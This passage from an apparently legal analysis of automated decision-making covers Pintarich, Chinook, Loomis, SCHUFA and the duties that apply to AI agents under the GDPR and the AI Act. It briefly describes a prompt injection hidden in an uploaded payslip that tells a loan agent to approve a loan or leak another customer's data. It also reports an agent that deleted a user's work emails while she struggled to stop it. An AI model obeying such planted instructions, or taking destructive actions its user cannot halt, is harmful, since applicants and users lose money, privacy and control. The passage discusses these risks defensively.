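The two laws clearly give different results in the second row, because California's test depends on what the officer did, while Colorado's also depends on what the score contributed. Under Standard 1, the results would have differed in the third row too, unless the lender could show that the score had only a trivial effect or that the officer had judged the case independently of it.

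### Token review or too many tools

California's high threshold gives a lender, employer or landlord a reason to claim that a person was involved. A mere click does not meet the three conditions, but, as under New York City's hiring law, the business is the first to judge whether it is covered, and applicants who get no notice are unlikely to complain.

Colorado's lower threshold makes this kind of avoidance harder, but it also covers more tools. CCIA (2026), a technology trade group, called the threshold "significantly lower" than California's and wanted the rules to tighten it. Crenshaw mainly objects that the presumption treats correlation as causation. A good officer and a good model will often agree, so the presumption can apply even when the officer would have refused the loan without the model.

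An example supports part of this objection. Suppose careful officers refuse 1,000 applications, and the model recommended refusal in 950 of them. If the officers would have refused 900 of those anyway, the model changed the result in only 50 cases, yet the presumption covers all 950. But nobody can identify the 50 from the results alone, and the applicants cannot see how the officers worked. The lender can easily produce better evidence by having officers record a provisional view before they see the score, so it seems fair to put the burden of proof on the lender, as long as the final rules accept this kind of evidence.

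Being covered by mistake is also less burdensome than it would have been under the 2024 Act. A small landlord who uses a scoring tool as one modest aid would have to post a notice, explain refusals and keep records for three years, but would not have to do an annual impact assessment. Reviews could be a heavier burden, though the law requires them only where they are commercially reasonable. Because these duties are light, Colorado can justify a lower threshold than California, where covered businesses must also offer an opt-out or an appeal. The drawback for applicants is that Colorado's duties do little to make the model more accurate or fair.

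## When is a computer's output an official decision?

The laws in California and Colorado presuppose that a decision was made and address what software contributed to it. Courts reviewing public authorities have sometimes had to determine first whether the authority made a decision at all. The answer may matter a great deal, because an official decision can bind the authority that made it, and the person affected can usually ask a court to review it. The rulings contain two competing views. One is that somebody must have reached the conclusion that the authority announced. The other is that a decision is whatever the authority issues as one, even if no official thought about it.

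### The letter from the tax office

In November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office told Joseph Pintarich that he owed $1,156,787.72. About $821,000 was tax and about $335,000 was interest for late payment. His accountant asked the office to cancel all the interest, which the law allows on grounds that include special circumstances.

Ian Celantano, the officer handling the request, spoke to Pintarich by phone in early December. According to Celantano's notes, Pintarich would pay the tax while the office considered the interest. Pintarich recalled hearing that once he paid, it would be "all over and done with". He asked for the agreement in writing so he could take it to his bank.

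Celantano keyed some details into a system that produces letters in bulk from templates, and the office sent the letter it generated without Celantano reading it. In the letter, the office agreed to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015 and described this as a payout figure that included estimated interest. The figure was nearly $318,000 less than the November balance. Celantano could not later explain how the sentence about interest had got into the letter. The bank relied on the letter in lending Pintarich the money, and he paid on time.

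The office went on considering the interest. It refused most of the request in 2015, and in 2016 it agreed to cancel only part of what Pintarich still owed. He argued in court that the letter had already cancelled the rest and that the office therefore had no power left to decide again.

Pintarich lost by two judges to one in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). All three judges thought the letter, read naturally, meant that his payment would settle the whole debt. But Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to cancel the interest required both a conclusion that someone had reached through a mental process and an outward act that expressed it. The letter was an outward act, but Celantano had not made up his mind about the interest. He even believed, wrongly, that he had no authority to cancel more than $75,000.

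The result is odd because the majority accepted that the letter contained one real decision, to give Pintarich until 30 January to pay. Neither Pintarich nor his bank could have told from the letter that Celantano had reached a conclusion on what one paragraph said but not on what the next said. The difference was in what Celantano had been thinking, and the main evidence of that came from Celantano and his notes.

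The majority conceded that this might seem unfair, and that people might be less able to rely on official letters. They expected such cases to be rare, and thought an authority would usually need evidence that a letter did not reflect a real conclusion. Before Pintarich paid, the office sent him three statements showing that interest was still accruing, which gave him some warning, but he had followed the letter's instructions and borrowed money to pay.

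During the appeal, the judges asked whether he also wanted to argue that the letter was a contract, or that the office could not go back on a promise he had relied on. He tried, but the court refused to hear either argument because he had not raised them at trial, where the office could have answered them with evidence. Later that year, the High Court declined to hear a further appeal.

### Justice Kerr's dissent

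Justice Kerr would have judged the letter objectively, by whether it arose from the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision. Celantano had the authority to cancel the interest, the office had given him the request, and he had meant to send a letter about it. Kerr thought this was no different from dictating a letter and signing a wrongly typed version without checking it. He pointed out that a court order is still a decision even if it fails to express what the judge intended.

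This test has limits. Kerr wrote that people could safely ignore a tax demand issued by a dog catcher. The test also doesn't make every official letter permanent, because Kerr distinguished between whether an authority has issued something in the form of a decision and whether that decision is valid. The tax office could have argued that its letter was an invalid decision, which Australian law sometimes allows an authority to disregard and make again. Instead, it argued that it had made no decision at all. Kerr thought that if authorities could do this, they could renounce their own letters at will.

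Kerr also doubted that such cases would stay rare, given how many Australian agencies already used automated systems for bulk decisions. "The legal conception of what constitutes a decision cannot be static", he wrote. If a decision always needs a human conclusion, a fully automated system cannot make one unless a statute treats its output as a decision. Someone whose application such a system had refused might be able to argue that the application was still open, but they might also struggle to appeal, because there would be no decision to appeal against. The majority, however, described their test as a general one that might not suit every issue.

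The dissent seems stronger on what citizens can rely on, but it gives little guidance on how much thought the law should require before an authority acts. A person may object to a refusal that nobody considered just as much as to a concession that the authority takes back.

### Official acts without an official

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since January 2017, allows an authority to issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means. As enacted, it applies only if another legal provision permits the automation and the authority has no discretion and no room for evaluation. A system could therefore set a fee from a fixed table, if the relevant law allowed it, but could not judge whether someone was reliable enough to hold a licence. Under section 24, an authority that uses automation must consider relevant facts that an applicant supplies and the automated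 process would miss.

Under section 43 of the Act, an administrative act takes effect with the content the authority communicated, even if the authority intended something else. The authority can correct obvious errors and withdraw unlawful acts, but section 48 restricts withdrawal when someone has relied on a grant of money and deserves protection. Tax has its own code, with a similar rule about communicated content. A German court hearing Pintarich's case would probably have started from how a reasonable recipient would read the letter, giving much less weight to what Celantano had been thinking, and then asked whether the office could still correct or withdraw it.

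Italy reached a similar position through its courts. Under a 2015 school reform, the education ministry used software to assign teachers to posts across the country. Some were sent to distant provinces even though, they said, posts they had asked for were available. In 2018 a regional court in Rome held that software could never replace an official's own assessment. But in ruling 2270 of April 2019, the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, accepted that automation could make large, standardised procedures faster and more impartial, and it treated the algorithm itself as an administrative act. It still ruled for the teachers, because nobody could explain how the software had assigned the posts.

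On this reasoning, a human mind is still involved, but earlier, when officials choose the rules that the software applies. The manager who set the cut-off in the loan example made the same kind of choice. The UK regulator's draft guidance does not count such a choice as human involvement in each refusal, but the Council of State was answering the different question of whether the authority was responsible for the result. The Council required the authority to disclose who had designed the algorithm, how it worked, what data it used and what it prioritised, so that a judge could review all of this.

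In December 2019, in rulings 8472 to 8474, the Council added that the software must not discriminate and that a person must be able to check the automated result and confirm or reject it. The Council also saw no reason in principle to keep algorithms out of discretionary decisions. Italian authorities can therefore automate more kinds of decision than section 35a allows, but they must keep a person involved, which German authorities don't have to do if they meet both of section 35a's conditions.

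### Australia's plans after Robodebt

Some Australian statutes already state that a computer's decision counts as the agency's own, and Kerr cited the law on registering business names as an example. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), written for people who prepare federal bills, advises that a system needs express legislative authority to make an administrative decision under legislation. This requirement resembles the first German condition.

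Australia has no general equivalent of the second. According to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2025), parliamentary committees examine whether a bill would automate decisions that call for judgment, such as whether someone is a fit and proper person or has made reasonable efforts, and whether it would apply fixed criteria to cases that officials should decide on their merits. But the committees can only advise. Barlow, in *NDIS reform bill proposes unprecedented automation of discretionary government decisions*, reports that a bill on the national disability insurance scheme would allow automation even where a law requires someone to exercise discretion or form a state of mind. An agency with that power would meet the *Pintarich* requirement by legal fiction, because the statute would treat the output as if an official had reached a conclusion.

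The pressure for reform comes mainly from Robodebt, an automated scheme that claimed back welfare payments. It often calculated debts by averaging a person's annual income across fortnights, although entitlement depended on what they had actually earned in each one. In November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, the Federal Court declared, with the government's agreement, that one such demand was invalid because the information available could not have satisfied a decision-maker that she owed the debt. An official who thought carefully about the same averages would have had no better basis for the demand, so requiring a person to consider each demand would not have fixed the scheme unless that person had also looked for better evidence.

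In July 2023, the royal commission on Robodebt recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. The government's public consultation ended in January 2025, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025), and in July 2026 ministers made the Attorney-General responsible for developing the framework, as iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports. On 7 September, independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a separate bill that would require agencies to tell people when automation had determined an outcome and would let humans override the result. The government is unlikely to support it, according to a news report reproduced in Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026).

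A narrower reform takes effect on 10 December 2026, when an amendment to the Privacy Act will require government agencies and the businesses the Act covers to describe their automated decisions in their privacy policies. Gilbert + Tobin's *Automated decision making transparency under the Privacy Act* explains that the duty applies when a computer program uses personal information to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making one. The duty covers only decisions that could reasonably be expected to significantly affect someone's rights or interests. According to Hamilton Locke's *Transparency in automated decision-making*, the policy must list the kinds of information the programs use and the kinds of decisions involved, separating decisions that programs make alone from those they contribute to.

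This threshold covers a good deal of automated advice. An Australian lender whose officer clicked to accept a model's recommendation would probably have to mention the model, even if the officer had studied the file. But the new duty is to disclose kinds of decisions, in a general document that few applicants read. Pintarich might have learned from it that the tax office used software in dealing with interest, but not that his own letter was a mistake.

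### The visa officer and the spreadsheet

In Canada, judges have had to consider the opposite problem, where immigration officers plainly issue the decisions but refused applicants argue that software made them. The software is Chinook, an Excel-based tool that the immigration department developed in 2018 to deal with growing numbers of applications. It displays information from applicants' files in columns and offers ready-made reasons for refusal, which officers can adapt. The department says Chinook uses no AI and neither makes nor recommends decisions (Karas and Asadi, 2026, *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*).

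In *Haghshenas v Canada* (2023), a man who had been refused a work permit argued that the decision was based on artificial intelligence. Justice Brown accepted that AI had assembled some of the input, but found that an officer had made the decision. Brown held that a court should ask whether the decision was reasonable, regardless of any use of AI, and that any other approach "would elevate process over substance". BC Injury Law's *Federal Court Greenlights Use of AI to Write Legal Decisions* quotes the main passages.

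The finding rested on little evidence. Prehar notes in *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision-making tools* that nobody had briefed the court on how Chinook worked and that the government had not answered the applicant's claims about it. If the department's description is right, Brown was also wrong to think the tool used AI. An officer's name on a refusal shows who issued it, but not how much of the file that officer read.

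The Federal Court of Canada had much more evidence to consider in *Mehrara v Canada* (2024). An officer had refused an Iranian woman and her son permission to enter Canada, where she planned to study management. The officer gave written evidence and answered questions from the applicants' lawyer. An immigration lawyer who researches Chinook supplied a 1,105-page affidavit, though Justice Battista gave no weight to the parts that were legal argument. He concluded that Chinook organised information and did not assess it.

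The court still did not have the spreadsheet the officer had used, because the department deleted such material every day. It also did not know how long the officer had spent on the application. The applicants had estimated the time available, but Battista found that their estimate was based on untested assumptions. He relied instead on a long-standing presumption that officials have considered all the evidence in front of them. Without it, he reasoned, officers would have to itemise and analyse every document in their reasons.

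This presumption puts the burden of proof on the applicant. In the Uber case, the Amsterdam court put it on the company, which seems fairer where only one side can keep records of how a reviewer worked. But the claim against Uber relied on a specific law on automated decisions, and the Canadian applicants had no such law.

Mehrara won anyway, because she had explained in detail how the course would help her restart a production business and the officer had not explained why that was unconvincing. In two 2023 cases, *Safarian* and *Khosravi*, the court had likewise set aside refusals that relied on stock phrases. In *Khosravi*, Justice Grammond warned that a tool giving an officer a "truncated vision" of an application could lead to an unreasonable decision.

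Ana Karen Juárez López, who wanted to take a diploma in personal fitness training, was less successful before the same judge. The file notes giving the officer's reasons had the same time stamp as the statement that the officer had used Chinook. The Federal Court of Canada (2025) held that the matching time stamps did not show how long the officer had spent on the application, or that the officer "did not really make the decision". Grammond is right about the time stamp, which may only record when someone saved the notes.

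Mehrara's detailed plan exposed the gaps in the officer's reasons, while Grammond found Juárez's explanation too vague to need a longer answer. The difference between the results had little to do with what the officers did, and an officer who never opened either file could have produced both. The Canadian courts presume that an officer considered the file, then review only the document the officer is supposed to have produced. In practice, this brings them close to the second idea of a decision.

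In 2025, the department began including officers' notes with refusal letters (IRCC's *Explaining application refusals* (2025)). The notes help show whether the reasons fit the evidence, but they are weaker proof that someone thought about the case if the officer chose the wording from Chinook's list. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* concludes that court cases are a poor way to learn how officials use software, and suggests access-to-information requests and new legislation.

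Prehar describes a different tool that may raise the question more directly. It sorts applications by complexity and appears to approve the eligibility of the simplest ones automatically. If so, software makes part of the decision for those applicants. They have no reason to complain, so a court may never have to consider who decided.

### A score the judge may consider

Judges use automated advice too. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, after prosecutors had linked him to a drive-by shooting. His presentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. He was rated high risk on all three scales. The judge mentioned the result when sentencing him to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision.

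In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the defendant argued that he could not challenge his COMPAS risk scores because the company kept its method secret, and that the scores described groups of offenders rather than him. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld his sentence. It allowed judges to consider a risk score, but not to use it to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. A judge must also name other factors that independently support the sentence. Sentencing reports that include COMPAS scores must carry written warnings, including one that studies had raised questions about whether such tools disproportionately rate minority offenders as high-risk.

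"Determinative" in *Loomis* sounds much like the "determining role" in the EU court's SCHUFA ruling, but the SCHUFA test depends on how lenders generally act. In *Loomis*, the court accepted that the score was not determinative because the sentencing judge had given other reasons and later said the sentence would have been the same without it. People are bad at identifying what influenced them, and a judge who has seen a "high risk" score cannot easily tell what they would have thought without it.

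Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's limited understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The court had refused to let the tool's maker submit a brief. As in *Haghshenas*, the judges were ruling on the influence of software that nobody had properly explained to them. France's 1978 rule avoided the question of influence by barring courts from relying even partly on a computer profile.

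### Five out of six matches

When the EU Court of Justice ruled on the screening of air passengers in June 2022, it had figures on what human review achieves. Under a 2016 directive, airlines send booking data to a national unit in each member state, which automatically checks it against police databases and criteria meant to identify possible terrorists and serious criminals. A human rights group challenged the Belgian law implementing the directive. In *Ligue des droits humains*, case C-817/19, the court upheld the directive but interpreted it strictly.

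The directive already required staff to review every match individually before passing it to the police or another authority. The court noted that in 2018 and 2019 the reviewers had rejected the matches for at least five out of every six people the system identified. An override rate this high is strong evidence that the reviewers used their own judgment, although it also shows how often the screening was wrong. It does not show whether the reviewers were right about the matches they upheld, or how many dangerous passengers the system missed.

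The court held that member states must give the reviewers clear and precise criteria for checking a match, and that authorities must prefer the result of the human review to the automated one. It also ruled out self-learning systems that could change the screening criteria without human intervention, partly because reviewers and passengers might be unable to find out why such a system had produced a match.

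In this ruling, the EU court took the idea that a decision needs a mind more seriously than the Australian court did in *Pintarich*. The Australian judges asked only whether an official had reached a conclusion, and because none had, the tax office was not bound by its own letter. The EU court held that the authority owes the passenger a duty to reach one. It also required the units to document their reviews so that a court could check whether they were lawful. Mehrara could not have obtained an equivalent record, because the Canadian department had already deleted it.

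## Which rules apply when an AI agent both decides and acts?

The EU's passenger-screening rules require a person to review a computer's match before it goes to the police. An AI agent may leave no room for that review, because the same system chooses a course of action and carries it out. Data protection authorities in Spain, the UK and France published papers on agents in 2026, and all three think existing law applies to agents. It is harder to say which part of an agent's work is the decision, and what human involvement means when the agent takes dozens of steps for each person.

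### From a goal to an action

An agent works in a cycle:

1. A person or another program gives the agent a goal.
2. Its language model breaks the goal into smaller tasks and plans an order for them.
3. The agent makes a tool call, which is an instruction to another program, such as a database search or a command to send an email.
4. The tool returns a result.
5. The model reads the result and chooses the next step, which may mean changing the plan.
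6. The agent repeats steps 3 to 5 until it reaches the goal, gives up or hits a limit that its owner has set.

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from the Spanish authority AEPD, describes an agent that notices a business trip in an employee's calendar. The agent compares hotels, checks exchange rates and transport, buys the tickets and sends the employee an itinerary. An organisation can fix the main stages of such a task in advance or let the model plan all of them. If the model plans them, two runs from the same starting point may follow different steps, because a slow reply from one tool can change what the agent does next.

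An organisation can also add steps at which the agent waits for a person's approval. The AEPD distinguishes four levels of autonomy. At the lowest, the agent proposes and a person acts, so the agent's outputs are recommendations in the ordinary sense. At the second, the person and the agent work together. At the third, the agent acts but consults someone or asks for approval. At the highest, the agent acts and a person only watches.

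### The loan refusal as a single process

Suppose the lender replaces its scoring system and its loan officer with one agent, which it tells to process each day's applications under its lending policy. The agent refuses one applicant, and several of its steps could be called the decision:

| What the agent does | Why someone might call this the decision |
|---|---|
| Collects a credit report and three months of bank transactions, but does not ask for payslips | Evidence that the agent never collects cannot help the applicant |
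| Finds no salary in the latest month and records the applicant's income as unstable | This finding pushes the score below the cut-off |
| Runs the scoring model | Under the SCHUFA judgment, a score that settles the outcome is itself a decision |
| Refuses, instead of asking the applicant a question or passing the file to a person | The agent selects an outcome from several that were open to it |
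| Sends the refusal letter | The lender commits itself, and the applicant learns the result |
| Marks the file "refused, unstable income" | The agent may start from this note if the applicant tries again |

The applicant had in fact changed jobs, and the new employer paid the salary into a different account. A payslip would have shown this.

If nobody at the lender took part in refusing a loan, the applicant does not have to single out one step in the process to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR. Software performed every step for the same controller, and the refusal significantly affects the applicant.

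The choice matters more for the explanation. An accurate description of the scoring model would not reveal the mistake, because the model worked properly on a wrong input. In a US refusal notice, "unstable income" would at least tell the applicant what to dispute. But the lender should take its reasons from a record of what the agent did rather than just ask the agent to explain itself, because, as the ICO warns, language models can describe invented facts convincingly.

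### When nobody approves the refusal

Using an agent does not in itself trigger Article 22. The AEPD gives the example of an agent that tracks events online and sends employees summaries that match their declared interests, which involves no automated decision in the article's sense. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, whether the article applies under the Spanish guidance depends on a decision's effects and on meaningful human intervention, not on how autonomous the technology is. By that standard, Article 22 clearly applies to the loan agent, and the lender needs one of the article's exceptions.

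The AEPD suggests starting an analysis by imagining that an office assistant or an outside travel agency did the same work. This helps with questions such as which data the task requires. It helps less with Article 22, because replacing the assistant with software can be what makes the article apply.

An agent that chooses its own evidence can also move a decision into a stricter legal category. The ICO warns that agents may infer and use sensitive information even when their goal does not require it, so the UK's stricter rules for sensitive data could apply to a lender that meant to use only ordinary financial data. The loan agent might find payments to a clinic, infer that the applicant is ill and treat the illness as a repayment risk. The developer of a conventional scoring model picks the inputs in advance, so a lender can check them before using the model. A lender using an agent would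 have to check everything the agent could read and infer, unless it restricted the agent's access.

### Approval given in advance

A lender might try to keep a person involved by having its credit director approve a whole class of actions, such as refusing all loans below £8,000 to applicants who score under the cut-off. The director has real authority and may have thought hard about the policy.

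The ICO's draft guidance on automated decisions requires review of each decision, so this approval would probably not count as involvement in any particular refusal. The lender could compare its director's policy with the draft's example of a business choosing which payment cards to accept. That comparison works for a rule that leaves nothing to assess, such as refusing applicants under 18, but not for the loan agent, which had to interpret a missing salary payment that the director knew nothing about.

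Advance approval makes more sense when the person giving it bears the consequences. In one of the ICO's examples, someone authorises an agent to make purchases up to a certain amount, but it must ask permission to go higher. The limit protects the buyer's own money, and the buyer can lower it after a bad experience. (Contract law determines whether the buyer is bound by an unwanted purchase.) The credit director's limit protects the lender's money, but the applicant has no say in it. Identical approval settings on two agents could therefore protect one person and be irrelevant to another.

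### Forty steps for one refusal

A lender could instead ask an officer to approve every step. If the agent takes 40 steps for each of 300 applications, the officer must give 12,000 approvals in an eight-hour day, or one every 2.4 seconds. This is only twice the average time Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on a claim.

The officer could be asked to approve only the final letter, but by then the agent has already chosen the evidence. An officer who reads a tidy summary that says "unstable income" has no reason to suspect that there is a second bank account. Small errors also accumulate, which the AEPD calls compounding errors. If each of 40 steps has a 99% chance of being right, and errors are independent, the chance that all of them are right is about 67%. Some mistakes will be harmless and the agent may correct others, but an officer who reviews only the last step has to find any that remain.

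The ICO also notes that the number of actions and decisions an agent needs to reach a goal could reduce the opportunity for people to intervene and correct it. In July 2026, France's data protection authority (CNIL) and its AI and Digital Council (CIANum) took a similar view in *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles*, writing that the number of actions and agents involved in a task makes the real degree of supervision hard to judge. They add that a human check at the end does not necessarily take a decision outside Article 22, and that purely formal approval is not enough. They attribute the requirement for more than formal approval to the SCHUFA judgment, but it comes more clearly from the European guidelines on automated decisions.

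The SCHUFA judgment is more useful for finding a decision among the earlier steps. If the finding of unstable income leads to refusal in almost all cases, it plays a determining role, and an applicant could argue that the agent made the decision at that step, before the officer saw anything. The UK draft might support the same argument. According to *Automated decision making ICO consults on guidance*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin, the ICO proposes an "expansive meaning" for "decision" that includes a conclusion or outcome. A finding about income is a conclusion, though the applicant would still have to show that its effect was significant.

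This argument would also help the applicant if the lender divided the work between several agents, with one collecting records, another scoring them and a third writing the letter. No single agent would have done everything needed to refuse the loan, but the applicant could still rely on the step that settled the result.

### Actions that are not decisions

An agent can harm a person without deciding anything about them. Suppose the loan agent had tried to resolve the missing salary by emailing the applicant's employer. The employer would have learned that the applicant wanted to borrow money, even if the lender then approved the loan.

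Article 22 would probably not cover that email. According to the AEPD, the article covers a decision without legal effects only if the decision could significantly affect someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a prolonged or permanent impact, or, in extreme cases, exclude or discriminate against people. An embarrassing email might do none of these. The AEPD deals with such cases separately, as "other automated actions", and gives the example of an agent that endangers confidentiality by sending emails or transferring files. The GDPR's general duties still apply, so the lender must manage the risk and limit the data it discloses, but the applicant cannot use Article 22 to demand human intervention.

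The AEPD's main answer is to control actions according to what they do. It recommends that organisations define points at which a person must approve an agent's next step, and suggests four kinds:

- high-impact actions, such as editing sensitive data or taking final decisions in health care
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications or making payments
- unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work
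- actions above a limit that the user has chosen, such as purchases over a certain amount.

This guidance does not create a new legal prohibition, and its second category is deliberately wider than Article 22. It would cover the email to the employer, because the disclosure can't be undone. It would also cover a harmless message confirming an appointment, and the refusal letter, even though the lender can still change its mind about the loan. Irreversibility is therefore a good guide to when later review will come too late, but it doesn't reliably show how much an action matters.

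The loan agent would also break the "Rule of 2" in the AEPD's guidance, a rule of thumb adapted from browser security. Under this rule, an agent should have human supervision if it processes untrusted material, has access to sensitive information and acts automatically. The loan agent reads documents that applicants upload, sees their finances and sends letters. A dishonest applicant could hide an instruction in a payslip telling the agent to approve the loan or reveal another customer's details. The lender could remove one of the three risks by requiring approval before the agent acts. The AEPD presents the rule as a minimum for security, so following it would not show that the agent complied with data protection law.

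CNIL and CIANum likewise suggest grading actions by risk and requiring human approval for critical ones. They also want people to be able to stop an agent, and mention an employee of a technology company whose agent deleted many work emails while she struggled to stop it remotely.

### What users do with approval requests

Requiring approval only for irreversible actions would reduce the officer's 12,000 approvals a day to about 300, one for each letter. The officer would then have 96 seconds for each, the same as before the lender bought the agent. If only the 60 refusals needed approval, the officer would have eight minutes for each, which might be enough to look for a second bank account.

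People may also stop reading approval requests. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the AI company Anthropic analysed use of its programming agent, Claude Code. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those with around 750 sessions. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong.

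Anthropic also examined tool calls by agents that its customers had built. About 73% appeared to have some human involvement, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. An AI model classified the calls, often with little context, and "some human involvement" does not mean that anyone reviewed the action carefully. The figures come from one supplier, and much of the activity was programming.

Watching and interrupting an agent may suit a programmer, who can usually restore an earlier version of the code, but it would be a weaker safeguard for loan applicants. If the agent refused an application that its supervisor had not looked at, the supervisor's ability to stop the agent would not meet the ICO's draft criteria for that refusal. The AEPD lists the familiar criteria of authority, competence and information, and adds independence from pressure and enough time for each decision, which a busy officer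 could lack despite meeting the other criteria.

### Agents with no single purpose

The EU AI Act avoids many of these difficulties because its high-risk rules do not depend on who takes the final decision. The law firm Mason Hayes & Curran notes in *Rise of the (Helpful) Machines* that the Act does not mention agents but can treat them as high-risk when organisations use them for purposes such as recruitment or credit scoring. CNIL and CIANum consider it settled that the Act covers agents, citing a European Commission FAQ, but add that the Act has no rules specifically for agents.

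Like the lender's scoring model, the loan agent assesses creditworthiness and profiles applicants, so it will be high-risk, with no exemption under Article 6(3), once those rules apply.

A general-purpose agent is harder to classify because the Act relies on the purpose its provider intends, and the same agent might both book flights and sort job applications. The Act recognises "general-purpose AI systems", which can serve many purposes, but a system that can do a high-risk task is not necessarily intended for it. An agent is high-risk if its provider advertises it for hiring, but may not be if the provider sells it as an office assistant and excludes hiring.

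A customer that puts a system to a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties. This rule works reasonably well when a company spends months adapting a product, but a manager could change an agent's use with one sentence, such as "go through these 40 applications and turn down the weak ones". The employer might then have to produce technical documentation and complete a conformity assessment for a system that it didn't build and cannot inspect. Few employers would realise this, and fewer still could comply before the agent finished the task.

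The agent could arrive at a high-risk use by itself. If a manager asks it to "fill the vacancy by Friday", it may rank the candidates without being told to. A regulator could reasonably treat ranking as part of what the manager requested. The case is less clear if the manager asks the agent only to arrange interviews and it drops some candidates because there are too few slots. Those candidates lose their chance at the job, although the provider did not intend this and the employer did not ask for it.

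The AI Act has separate rules for makers of general-purpose models, which apply whatever customers do with the models. These rules include documentation requirements but do not entitle a rejected candidate to an explanation. The European Data Protection Board and the Commission are preparing guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR fit together, which CNIL and CIANum expected by the end of 2026. CNIL and CIANum suggest that the Board also produce recommendations specifically for agents.

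### Colorado's "action" and California's "replace"

Colorado's law on automated decision-making fits agents better in one respect. It covers an "action" as well as a decision, so an applicant doesn't have to identify when the loan agent decided, as long as the agent's output materially influenced the result.

The law's exclusions could still cause trouble when an agent does several jobs. The Colorado General Assembly excluded customer service triage and workflow management, unless they materially influence someone's access to a service. It also excluded activities relating to technologies for fraud prevention, such as identity checks, without that condition. If the loan agent froze an application because it suspected a false identity, the lender might argue that this was fraud prevention, even though the applicant got no loan. The lender would need a record of why the agent stopped the application,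 whereas with separate systems it would be fairly clear which one had stopped it.

The exclusion for chat tools should not cover the loan agent, because refusing a loan and changing the lender's records go beyond giving people information or recommendations. Connecting an agent to a loan system also looks very much like configuring it for consequential decisions, which rules out the exclusion. A general assistant that only told someone which lenders to try would have a stronger claim to the exclusion. The company that made the underlying model may not have a developer's duties if it did not actually know that the lender had built the model into the agent.

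California's replacement test easily covers an agent that works alone. The credit director's advance approval would not help the lender, because the director approved the policy before there was any output to analyse. Assuming again that California's exemption for lenders' financial data does not apply, the main arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | GDPR Article 22 | Colorado | California |
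|---|---|---|---|
| The agent refuses alone | Applies | Covered | Covered |
| The agent refuses under the director's advance approval | Probably applies | Covered | Covered |
| An officer approves each letter after reading only the agent's summary | Probably applies | Covered | Probably covered |
| An officer examines the records and then decides | Applies only if an earlier output counts as the decision | Presumed covered, but the lender may be able to rebut this | Not covered |

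In the last row, the officer would have to look beyond the records the agent collected. Otherwise, the officer could read every page and still miss the payslip.

### Did the law ever depend on a pause?

One view is that existing law already covers agents because it is concerned with what happens to people, so a refused loan is treated the same whether a scorecard or an agent produced the refusal. According to the news site TechRound, recent papers from UK regulators consistently show that most existing rules apply to agents, and that organisations are accountable whether a person or an agent acts. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) quotes Richard Nevinson of the ICO as saying that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance".

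The opposing view is that the rules assume someone has time to consider advice before it is carried out. Freshfields' *Autonomous AI Agents and the GDPR* (2026), a law firm's commentary, describes how one instruction to reschedule client meetings can set off searches and messages "with no human decision at any individual step". The firm thinks most organisations' data protection procedures were not designed for this. CNIL and CIANum similarly note that the GDPR itself dates from a time when people mostly determined how data would be processed, for purposes they had defined beforehand, but they still regard its principles as essential.

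The first view is right about most refusals. The law has never required a pause between decision and action in every case. A cash machine that declines a withdrawal, for example, has always done both in one process.

Unlike a cash machine, an AI agent may take steps that nobody chose in advance. The bank knows which facts its machine checks, but the lender may not know that its agent will treat a missing salary payment as unstable income, or email an employer, until the agent has done so. This makes the duties that an organisation must perform beforehand, such as assessing the risks and telling people about the logic involved, less effective. The ICO gives the example of an AI agent that assesses a prospective tenant using information from a vast number of sources. If one source is wrong, the error and its effects may be hard to trace.

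The lack of a pause matters most when an action cannot be undone. An applicant who is refused a loan can contest the refusal and still get the loan, but human review cannot recall a sent email or restore a deleted file. The second view is therefore strongest for actions that cause lasting harm without being significant decisions, which is also where Article 22 is weakest.

Both views depend on someone being able to find out afterwards what the agent did. CNIL and CIANum propose letting users see, for each task, the data used, the agents and outside services involved, and the order of their exchanges. This record would help the lender find the missing payslip, but it would help the applicant only if the lender had to share the relevant part.

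The ICO's call for evidence on this, which closed on 20 November, covered six themes, including logging and who counts as the controller of an agent's processing (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). Its 30 detailed questions asked about logs that reveal tampering and ways to identify individual agents (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*). The answers will inform the UK's statutory code on AI and automated decisions, and the ICO plans separate guidance on agents in 2026/27. The French note is more tentative. Inside Privacy's *Automated Decision-Making* describes it as exploratory and says it announces no follow-up guidance.

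## Who is bound by what an AI agent does?

The loan agent works for the lender, and its mistakes harm the applicant. But consumers have begun to use their own agents. OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots in September 2026 and opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. A Dot can browse, send email and shop through the accounts its user has connected. If it buys the wrong thing, contract law will mostly treat the purchase as the user's own act, whether or not anyone decided to make it.

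### Contracts that nobody reviewed

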